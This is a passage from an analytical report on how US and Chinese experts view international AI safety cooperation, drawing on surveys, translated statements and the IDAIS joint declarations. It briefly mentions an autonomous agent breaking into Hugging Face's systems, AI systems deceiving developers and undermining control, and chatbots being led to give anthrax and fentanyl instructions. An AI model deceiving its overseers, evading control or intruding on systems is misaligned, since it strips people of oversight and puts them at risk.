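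"International coordination" is also vague, and it was listed alongside measures that act directly on an AI system. If asked what prevents plane crashes, most people would probably rate sound engines and regular inspections above international aviation agreements, although those agreements are one reason airlines everywhere inspect their planes. Similarly, testing came top in this survey, but getting China to test its models as thoroughly as the US does would take coordination. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that respondents would leave coordination out. The order of the options may also have affected the ratings, since it was the same for every respondent.

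Doubts about enforcement also played a part. Several respondents who answered "other" on arms control questioned whether anyone could design or enforce an agreement. In written comments, those who answered the nuclear section broadly agreed that nobody yet has a robust way to verify how a country uses AI in its nuclear command systems. Only 26% of them were content to rely on informal norms alone.

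Despite their doubts, the specialists did not reject agreements. Confidence-building measures were more popular than bans, and exchanging information requires much less enforcement than a ban. Others commented that non-binding norms should come before formal agreements. Many of these specialists seem to want to start with modest steps while working towards verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), also describes both scepticism that diplomacy will reduce the risk and eagerness for confidence-building measures.

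The CFR results only partly fit this. Most CFR respondents thought a binding treaty would help if countries adopted one, so their low forecasts must come largely from doubt that countries will do so. Possible obstacles include enforcement and mistrust between the US and China.

Neither survey included a question about whether China would sign an agreement or keep it, so neither measured that mistrust directly. The indirect evidence is mixed. When the security specialists ranked threats to US national security from AI, 72% put adversarial misuse among their top three. They also ranked the loss of US technological superiority to an adversary's AI among the leading military concerns. These answers show that they regard rivals as dangerous, but fear of a rival can lead people to want arms control as well as to doubt it. The US and the Soviet Union, for example, signed their nuclear treaties while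 each had missiles aimed at the other.

Respondents may have doubted Washington as much as Beijing. An American who expects no treaty because the White House opposes global governance would give the same slider score as one who expects China to cheat. Only 5% of CFR's respondents thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI. One of the security specialists predicted that safety would "continue to occupy a back seat" to rapid development and blamed domestic pressure to deregulate.

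The results may also be out of date. Both surveys were under way during the Beijing summit in May and closed before the Washington summit in September. The security survey ended just before OpenAI disclosed in July that an autonomous agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Mauro reports. In August the UK government's testers published their own report on a security incident. Respondents might now be more hopeful about cooperation, more frightened of AI, or both.

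### How much would they give up?

Respondents split almost evenly on the speed-or-safety question in the table, which required something like a trade-off. But their answers, like those of the AI researchers who favoured caution, don't show who wants an international agreement.

Respondents also said how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Respondents then estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than 10 million people, before 2050. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and another 16% put it in the same range.

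These add up to 61%, which is a different figure from the 61% who support arms control. The clearest cases are the 45%, about 25 people, whose answers imply that the US is already taking more risk for the sake of leadership than they consider acceptable.

This is the survey's closest evidence that some specialists would give up a lead over rivals, but it doesn't show that they would. Their estimates covered catastrophes caused by anyone's AI. Specialists who believe that a Chinese or privately built system could cause the catastrophe anyway might choose to keep the American lead, since giving it up might not reduce the risk at all. An agreement that slowed everyone would remove that problem, but the survey didn't ask whether they would accept one.

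Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that a few respondents addressed the trade-off in their own words. Some wanted to move resources into arms control even if that meant less raw capability, while others put winning the competition first. The first group prioritizes cooperation in the strict sense, but the report doesn't give the number who held each view.

For its 2015 report card on international cooperation, CFR asked the heads of think tanks in the Council of Councils to prioritise ten global issues. The list included cyber governance, climate change and nuclear nonproliferation, but not AI. A similar ranking that included AI would show whether foreign-policy institutes now place it above or below those older problems, but not what they would give up to make progress.

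### The missing surveys in China and Europe

No comparable survey of foreign-policy or security specialists in China appears to exist. CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University, has polled the Chinese public on international security but doesn't seem to have asked specialists such questions. The closest Chinese evidence is the 2024 survey of students at two Beijing universities, few if any of whom advise the government.

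There is no separate survey of European specialists either. More than a fifth of the Atlantic Council's respondents came from Europe, but Aylward and colleagues mainly compare the Global South with everyone else. The European views in CFR's survey come from about a dozen people. This evidence doesn't show whether European security officials are more hopeful about AI treaties than American ones.

Surveying Chinese specialists would be difficult. Even in the US, this community had been "very difficult to reach," Bridget Williams said at the launch that Mauro describes. Williams is a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the security survey. The American respondents answered in confidence, for an American think tank that many of them probably knew. A researcher at a Chinese ministry's institute would have less reason to trust a promise of confidentiality, whether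 it came from abroad or from a Chinese university.

The choice of question would also matter, because support for arms control would mostly match Beijing's public position. A more informative question would be whether China should admit foreign inspectors to its data centres if the US did the same. Beijing's public position doesn't clearly answer that, and American specialists haven't been asked it in a survey either.

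## Analyses of what experts have said and written

Polls have reached few AI researchers in China and almost no Chinese security specialists. But many of them give speeches, write articles and advise their government in public, and several groups have collected what they said. These groups usually search for texts about AI, translate the Chinese ones, sort everything by topic and compare the two countries.

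A collection of experts' statements can prove that some experts hold an opinion. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, the president of a Washington defence think tank, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he suspected China had no debate about AI's risks comparable to the American one. A few translated speeches are enough to refute this, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* responds to Mahnken by describing the views of three leading Chinese scientists.

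Collections are much worse at showing how common an opinion is. Suppose that 100 Chinese professors have written about AI policy. Fifteen discuss human extinction, and 12 of them call for cooperation with the US, as do 20 of the other 85. Someone who compiles a collection by searching for "existential risk" will find only the 15, 80% of whom call for cooperation, compared with 32% of all 100. The 32% may itself understate support, since some professors may favour cooperation without having written about it.

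### A search for people worried about extreme risks

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compares how experts in the two countries describe the dangers of advanced AI and the prospects for cooperation. Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They took further search terms from the results, such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and for "alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They used English translations where they found them, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the rest. They searched for American experts' views in a similar way.

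The researchers favoured senior academics at top universities, people at frontier AI companies, officials, and anyone likely to advise officials. On the American side, they looked mainly for statements made by policymakers or to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress. Professors who never advised the government were therefore unlikely to be included.

Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were unlikely to include a professor who thinks such risks are far-fetched. They acknowledge that they searched this way and did not try to describe the debate over whether the risks are plausible. They also call their method subjective and neither systematic nor comprehensive. They conclude that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars worries about existential risk, but their search can't show how large that minority is.

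Four of the five quotations from China on cooperation are attributed to a single government text, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The fifth comes from Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, who said in 2022 that AI research and governance need people from different fields all over the world. Zhang also mentioned law, morality and ethics, so the remark is at least as much about bringing in other disciplines as about relations between countries.

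Both American quotations on cooperation are also official. One is from the summary of a Senate bill and the other from the strategy of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The bill directed officials to seek coalitions with "like-minded countries", a phrase that American politicians seldom apply to China. The institute hoped more broadly for safety practices that the whole world would adopt, but China was not part of the network of institutes that the US and its partners were then setting up.

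The paper shows that both governments had spoken in favour of some kind of international cooperation by 2024. It includes almost nothing about what independent experts in either country wanted, except for the IDAIS statements, which it quotes separately because Chinese and Western scientists signed them together. It has no section on Europe. The American quotations on risk include one from Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, because he was testifying to the US Senate.

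### Comparing documents from governments and companies

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, used a more systematic method. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Bilingual researchers went through them line by line and marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, which produced 430 quotations. They adapted their categories from a Georgetown University scheme.

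Two of them then independently judged how far the countries agreed in each category. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed agreement, "moderate" that it also showed important differences, and "weak" that most of it showed different views. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often their initial ratings matched, so readers can't tell how many ratings were borderline.

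| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI itself to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
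| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on chips and data; liability; pilot schemes |

Some of the moderate ratings hide large differences. For example, developers and officials in both China and the United States evaluate models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", with gambling and pornography, whereas President Biden's executive order on AI addressed how much a model would help a person build a weapon compared with what they could already find online. Testers in the two countries could therefore agree that chemical risks matter but disagree about what to measure.

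The table leaves out the finding most relevant to cooperation. Both governments said they wanted to work with other countries on AI governance, but Siddiqui and colleagues found the statements so broad that it was "unclear if there is any actual overlap". China's internet regulator, for instance, promised international exchanges "in an equal and mutually beneficial way", which hardly any government would object to.

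Agreement on a risk also doesn't show that anyone wants to deal with it jointly. China and the US both require seat belts, for example, but didn't need a treaty to do so. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which talks might succeed, but they note that the subjects with the most common ground aren't necessarily those where talks would be most valuable. They also proposed that the two governments discuss how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. Bessent described much the same aim for the official talks in May 2026.

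The comparison leaves out think-tank reports and international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people. This sensibly guards against statements made for foreigners, but it limits what the comparison can show about experts, because it also removes many of the texts in which they discuss cooperation. The main exception is two Chinese proposals for an AI law, which legal scholars helped to write.

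The two halves of the collection also draw on different kinds of sources. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from the executive branch and only 22 from companies, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations. An apparent difference between China and the US may therefore partly be a difference between companies and officials. The American half also relies heavily on Biden's executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, before the paper came out. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that some American interests, such as influence over technical standards, had survived earlier changes of president.

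### Concordia AI's reports and translations

Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese expert opinion on AI risk comes through Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. It published its first overview, *State of AI Safety in China*, in October 2023. The newest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website, according to *AI Safety in China*, the organisation's newsletter on events between editions.

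Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (spring 2024) covers technical research, Chinese and international governance, company practices, expert views and public opinion. It concentrates on frontier AI and excludes autonomous weapons. According to its summary, Chinese experts had moved on to fairly specific proposals in the preceding months, including "red lines" that AI must not cross and a minimum level of funding for safety research. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a summary of the 2023 edition, had already described expert discussion of frontier risks as more mainstream than a year earlier.

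The 2024 edition also shows how a rule for inclusion can change a result. Concordia counted 11 key Chinese research groups working on AI safety, down from 13 in the first edition, because it had tightened its criteria and now required a group to have a senior researcher with at least three papers on frontier safety. The number of Chinese papers on frontier safety had risen from about six a month to nearly 15, so the lower count of groups doesn't indicate declining interest.

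Concordia also runs a website of translated writings by Chinese experts, which it announced in *AI Safety in China #1*. Other collections draw heavily on the site. Wasil and Durgin quote four Chinese experts and cite it for all four. Siddiqui and colleagues took some of their Chinese government documents from Concordia's 2023 report. Papers that agree about Chinese opinion may therefore be repeating one organisation's choices, and experts whom Concordia has not translated can easily go unnoticed abroad.

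Concordia itself favours international cooperation. Three of its staff, including its founder Brian Tse, argued in The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* that China has "the desire, foundation, and expertise" to help reduce catastrophic risks. Two of the three were employed to promote international cooperation. Concordia also briefed Western organisations, including Brookings and Google DeepMind, on its first report. It works in Beijing, where publishing a collection of attacks on government policy would be risky.

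Even so, Concordia AI reports things that don't help its case. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a safety report by a major think tank with ties to the Chinese state. The think tank accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. Most collections lack such direct evidence about priority. It suggests that talks on loss of control might matter less to some Chinese institutions than their speeches imply.

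### What Chinese experts wanted from the 2026 talks

Concordia AI's most useful material on cooperation dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises four Chinese publications from that week. All four favour working with the US on AI, but the limits they set on cooperation are more interesting than their support for it.

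Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommended narrow steps where the two countries clearly share a risk, such as exchanges between specialists on testing models, joint crisis exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. She was concerned that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. Many of the American security specialists surveyed that summer wanted something similar, preferring confidence-building measures to bans for AI in nuclear systems.

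Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He suggested extending it to other nuclear powers, including the UK, France and Russia, and adding detailed rules for assessing risks. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the countries would have to agree on which uses to ban.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set firmer conditions. In her view, China and the US could exchange incident reports and evaluation methods, but China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington wrote alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers, and she wanted the Global South to take part in global governance.

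The fourth text came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. It argued that only China and the US have the resources and influence to bring other countries to an effective framework. This view is rather different from Cai's worry about a "closed club" of technological powers, although a person could hold both.

These experts support cooperation, though Xiao and Sun have low expectations of its more ambitious forms. The four summaries include no concessions that China should make to reach an agreement, and Cai's conditions are mostly things she wants the US not to do. The experts might not oppose concessions, but their articles provide no evidence that they would put cooperation ahead of China's own AI development.

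### MIRI's list of promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Americans often object that China would never take part. MIRI replied to this objection with *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a short memo of Chinese statements that it published in April 2026 and revised in July and October. According to the memo, the statements demonstrate a Chinese "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

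MIRI is open about the memo's purpose, and the memo is not a neutral sample of statements. The October version has 13 entries, none of which quotes a Chinese company. Eight quote or describe the Chinese leadership, diplomats, official documents or international declarations, and a ninth is about CnAISDA. The other four concern individual experts, and three of those include Zeng Yi, whose surveys and views on AI risk were already well known abroad.

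Most of the experts' quotations are about danger more than cooperation. Zeng, for example, says that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. He also signed the 2023 call for a pause, which is closer to a demand for joint action. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who helps to lead CnAISDA, complains that existing agreements between countries are fragmented and less effective than they should be. His complaint is consistent with wanting better agreements but doesn't show what he thinks they should contain.

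Xiao Qian is the clearest advocate of cooperation among the experts on the list. MIRI cites an April 2025 article in which she argued for rebuilding trust between China and the US to deal with existential risks. Her remark that a sweeping framework is unrealistic appeared in May 2026, two months before the July version. Neither that version nor the October one includes it, although it bears directly on the kind of agreement MIRI wants.

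The changes between versions all strengthen the case. In April, MIRI relied on a magazine's report that Xi Jinping took fears about AI seriously. By July, MIRI had replaced this with a better source, Xi's speech that month at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where he called for measures to prevent a loss of control. The October version added a warning about self-improving AI from China's main committee for cybersecurity standards. These are good additions, and they show that official concern had become more explicit. But no version includes any statement that counts against the case.

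In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called on American laboratories to slow down at the frontier, the state newspaper China Daily called the idea a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, Beijing could be sincere in every statement on MIRI's list and still refuse a halt.

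MIRI also writes that China has "consistently" signalled a willingness to engage since at least 2017, and cites that year's national AI plan. The same plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The memo's list leaves out contrary statements, so it cannot show that China has been consistent. It does show that senior Chinese officials and a few prominent scientists have repeatedly said in public that AI could escape human control and that countries should work together on it.

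### Reading public statements by Chinese experts

Critics doubt that such statements mean much. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* partly agrees. It says that experts who understand the system generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may repeat a message when told to without agreeing with it. But where the leadership has not yet settled on a position, experts have considerable freedom, and what they choose to say then is some evidence of what they think.

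The date of a statement therefore matters. In September 2021 an expert committee of China's science ministry published a set of ethical norms, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that this was soft law from a single ministry and did not necessarily reflect the Party leadership's views. In July 2026 Xi used almost the same words. The committee's statement is better evidence of what experts believed than a similar statement by a Chinese professor now, because the committee made it before Xi did and the professor would be following him.

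General calls for cooperation have matched official policy since at least the 2017 plan. Experts have more room to differ over how to cooperate, such as whether to invite other nuclear powers, which incidents to report, or how narrow the first steps should be. Xiao, Sun and Cai answer such questions differently, so their articles are more informative than a general call for unity.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources from Chinese platforms, many of them speeches at events in China with entirely Chinese audiences. Nobody promoted these sources in English, and their main effect has been on how Chinese people see AI. They would be a very poor way to deceive Western readers, which is good evidence against the common suspicion that Chinese experts talk about AI safety to reassure foreigners.

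This argument is convincing about fear of AI but less convincing about the wish to cooperate, because many of the best-known calls for cooperation had foreign audiences. In MIRI's list, a vice premier spoke at Davos, an ambassador addressed the UN Security Council, Zeng and Xue joined a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, and Xiao wrote for a website about US-China relations. Zhang Bo, by contrast, has called for international cooperation several times, and the essay relies mostly on Chinese-language sources. Searching Chinese journals and speeches for similar calls would be more useful than listing more remarks made abroad.

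Statements made to a Chinese audience aren't necessarily sincere either. That audience includes officials and funders, and a scientist may hope for a larger safety budget. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. The essay itself suggests that some experts comment on AI safety partly to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, especially if they took up the subject recently and have little to say about it.

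How experts spend their own budgets is a better test of their priorities than what they say. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory has one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and has said that people should invest as much in dealing with risks as in development, but his academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou's statements about safety are therefore more convincing than Huang's. A similar test of their support for international cooperation would have to be based on their joint work with foreign partners.

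People who have studied some of these experts closely think their concern is real. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the founders of CnAISDA as policy entrepreneurs who "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks and want common international standards. It adds that safety became a possible priority in China but remained secondary to economic growth. This also seems the most likely reading of the public record.

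Translation can still mislead readers, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Concordia writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Wasil and Durgin's quotations under this heading range from machines that resist human control to content that violates "core Socialist values". An American who reads that a Chinese expert wants cooperation on AI safety may think of joint tests of AI models for bioweapons risks, when the expert also means controlling political speech.

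### Western experts have funders and audiences too

The same checks apply to Western statements. Mahnken, for instance, was speaking to a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party when he warned that worrying about risks could make the US too slow. He may well believe this, but a witness before that committee has little to lose by describing China as reckless, just as a professor in Beijing has little to lose by praising the United Nations.

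Official texts go out of date quickly in both countries. In 2024, under Biden, the US AI Safety Institute wrote of an "inclusive" international network. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Praise for the network from an American civil servant is therefore better evidence of personal conviction today than it was in 2024.

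For experts outside government, money is usually the bigger influence. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* points out that people in San Francisco, Washington or London can earn a very good living working on AI risk. China has almost no independent funding for this work. Its charity law places charities under the Party's leadership, and graduates who care about AI risk are expected to find a "real" job. A young Chinese researcher who works on AI risk anyway gives up more than a British researcher at an institute funded by people who fear an AI catastrophe.

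The British researcher may still be sincere, because people also look for employers who already share their views. But counting statements from such institutes partly measures what donors want to fund. The institutes' staff reveal more about their own views when they contradict donors or write about matters on which donors have no settled view.

The people who make the collections deserve the same scrutiny. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and his paper recommends further dialogues and suggests a topic for IDAIS. Concordia promotes cooperation, MIRI wants a global halt, and Wasil and Durgin hoped to inform possible agreements. Sceptics have mostly replied with essays. In *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, China Media Project reports that its researchers easily got Chinese chatbots to give instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl. This is a reason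 to doubt how well Chinese regulation works, but it is little evidence of what Chinese experts want.

The most credible findings are those that run against the hopes of the people who collected the experts' statements. Siddiqui and colleagues wanted to find common ground but could not tell whether the two governments meant the same thing by "international cooperation". Concordia wanted to show that China's experts were ready to work with the US. The experts it quoted were ready to do so, but mainly on narrow problems and on terms that the US government had not set alone.

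## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Joint statements depend less on a compiler's choices than lists of quotations do, because the signatories agreed on the wording and signed it alongside colleagues from a rival country. Since 2020, Chinese and Western scientists have published roughly a dozen such statements on AI, and many of the same people have worked on them.

### Misunderstanding or conflicting interests?

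The series begins with an academic paper by five scholars, including Zeng Yi, from the University of Cambridge, Peking University and the Beijing Academy of AI. They drew on a July 2019 workshop on trust between cultures, held by scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people usually underestimate how much misunderstanding undermines trust, compared with real disagreement over values. The five scholars didn't measure either barrier, and they accept that deep disagreements will remain, for instance over how the individual should relate to the state.

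ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' best example of a misunderstanding comes from the translation of China's 2017 AI plan. Some English versions give the plan's goal for 2030 as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", while others have "a primary AI innovation center", because Chinese has no articles. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would dominate the AI industries by 2030. Gabbott reports in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* that Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, called this a misreading of the plan. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also discuss China's "social credit" system. It was a patchwork of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud and local corruption, but many Westerners imagine it as a single score for every citizen. Chinese scholars at the workshop admitted that they had mistakenly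 treated American attitudes to privacy as those of the whole West.

According to the paper, even people whose values differ can agree on a rule for different reasons. A Buddhist and a Western liberal may support the same human right while disagreeing about what a person is. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorised agreement, and most treaties depend on such agreements.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues propose joint research projects, translations of important papers, conferences that alternate between continents, and exchange programmes for doctoral students and postdocs. These proposals are modest, since universities can do most of this without government permission, except for visas. The group followed some of its own advice by publishing the paper in Chinese too, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh started a series of translations, according to CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extreme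 risks. The workshops continued until 2022, as *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023) records.

One objection is that conflicting goals divide countries more than misunderstandings do. Even with perfect translations, Washington might want to keep advanced chips from China, and Beijing might want to catch up. In an example from the paper itself, 28 countries supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2018. China favoured a ban on using them on the battlefield but not on developing or producing them, while the US, Russia, the UK, France and Israel opposed a ban. These positions seem to reflect military calculation more than misunderstanding.

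ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer this objection with two historical examples. Arms control experts gave the US and the Soviet Union a shared understanding of the nuclear problem, and scientists helped to coordinate national policies on the ozone layer. But neither superpower wanted a nuclear war, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. In both cases experts helped governments to act on an interest they already shared. These examples are encouraging for work on problems such as keeping pathogen designs away from terrorists, but much less so for an agreement that would require one side to give up its lead. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not analyse power and political tension properly, and they call for more research on both.

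Ó hÉigeartaigh himself later pointed to companies' interests. He told Gabbott, "If there is a race, it's between U.S. tech companies," and worried that they cite China to justify moving too fast. If so, some misunderstandings persist because they are useful to somebody, and better translation won't remove them.

Governments and experts can also want different things. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that consultations before a 2026 intergovernmental dialogue on AI drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. Scientists from two countries may therefore agree with each other more easily than with their own governments.

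### The five IDAIS statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the longest series of joint statements. Their founders are the scientists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

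| Meeting | Signatories (working in China) | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | 19 (4) | Registration and outside audits of powerful models; a third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24 (13) | No development of AI that copies or improves itself without human help, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
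| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 31 (11) | Emergency agreements between states; safety guarantees from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 32 (15) | Compulsory testing and monitoring; verifiable red lines, supported by an international body; research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | The four founders and others | Tests before release; limits on access to dangerous abilities; shared warnings about threats; screening of DNA orders |

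The counts for the first four meetings come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Another IDAIS list includes one or two more names for Ditchley Park and Venice, among them Zhang's for Venice.

The first statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) came out just before the Bletchley summit, where governments signed a much vaguer declaration. Its signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund safety research in at least the same proportion. Few later IDAIS demands have had such a clear cost. Most of the signatories were professors, though, and would not have had to pay for this themselves.

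More Chinese than Western participants signed in Beijing. The Chinese signatories included Zhang Peng, head of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. No Western AI company was represented. The signatories compared their task to the scientific contacts that helped avert nuclear war, and they called for a ban on certain kinds of AI. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS, the meeting's organiser. The Chinese signatories backed a specific ban on self-improving AI more than two years before Xi Jinping spoke publicly of measures against a loss of control, so they weren't simply following him.

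The Venice statement called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to treat it as a separate area of cooperation, even if they compete elsewhere. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems did not cross the Beijing red lines. According to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an international body would coordinate the work, and countries could require compliance with global standards for access to their markets. Conditional market access is the IDAIS proposal closest to a treaty with penalties.

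The Shanghai meeting dealt with evidence that AI systems already deceive their developers and undermine efforts to control them. It took place alongside the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and *Special Edition*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, calls the resulting statement the "Shanghai Consensus". The signatories again called for an international body, this time to coordinate standards and verify red lines. Two of them, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and they probably would not have signed if the idea had been unwelcome there. Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory helped to host the meeting, attended but is not listed as a signatory. There may be a mundane reason for this, but his attendance alone does not show that he endorsed the statement.

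The London statement is much more detailed. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") carries the full text in both languages. The signatories predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities, and that biological misuse would follow. They said the US and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell all signed.

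On cyberattacks, the scientists wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds. A model above a threshold would have to pass tests before release, and its release might be delayed. They wanted this written into a "legal compact" because they thought voluntary promises would not be enough. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access, so that defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models. On biology, they asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, coordinated between countries, and for developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data.

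### How the requests changed

The requests became more specific between 2023 and 2026, though not steadily. The Ditchley Park statement had named a share of spending, whereas the later Venice statement mostly described institutions that did not exist. The biggest change in London was in the kind of cooperation requested. Each major AI country would build its own capacity to test models, and governments would share warnings about threats. The London statement omits the international body that the signatories had wanted in Venice and Shanghai.

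The London statement's demands would therefore be easier for two governments that distrust each other to accept. Neither would have to let the other inspect its laboratories, and both have reason to fear terrorists and criminals. The scientists may have chosen these demands because they had become more realistic about governments, or because they thought the danger too close to wait for a new institution. The text supports at least the second explanation, since it calls the cyber threat "imminent". A month after the statement, Bessent announced a similar aim for the official talks, though there is no evidence that the scientists influenced him.

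One of the London demands could slow Chinese companies down. The signatories considered delays particularly important for frontier open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall after release. Chinese developers produce the best of these models, and Cai Cuihong warned against restrictions on open-source models. Yao and Zhang's support for the demand is therefore better evidence of their priorities than another call for global unity would be, although the delays would not hurt either of them personally.

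### The World Internet Conference framework

Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked together again on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025). They led the programme, which had contributors from more than 40 organisations. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of an annual event run with China's internet regulator.

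Most of these organisations are Chinese, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, the model developer MiniMax, all three big state telecoms companies and several universities. The Western contributors were mainly academics in Britain and Germany, such as the computer scientist Wendy Hall at Southampton and the philosopher Vincent Müller at Erlangen-Nürnberg. No American university or AI developer is on the list. All 14 members of the writing group came from Chinese institutions or from the World Internet Conference itself.

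The framework would put the United Nations at the centre. A new AI safety platform would get its mandate from the General Assembly, set standards and have some power to oversee how countries apply them. Conventions could gradually turn these standards into legal obligations. The proposals borrow from existing bodies throughout. They include a common scale of AI risks like the one for nuclear accidents, prompt notification when a frontier model proves dangerous, and shared tools for safety tests. In an emergency, countries would coordinate to suspend risky experiments, stop the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows.

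Other recommendations reflect what Beijing and many poorer countries want from cooperation. The authors propose development funds, technology transfer and lighter obligations for countries with less technology. They also criticise export controls, which they say make countries less willing to work together. The preface uses the phrase "community with a shared future for humankind", a favourite of Xi's.

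A contributor's name on this document is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature on an IDAIS statement, because the list includes people who only supplied comments. Müller may have improved a paragraph about risk without having any view on chip exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, helps to lead the project and had by then been working with Zeng for over five years. The project uses so much official Chinese phrasing that a Cambridge academic in his role invites criticism at home. His commitment to cooperation is therefore hard to doubt, but he may not agree with every recommendation.

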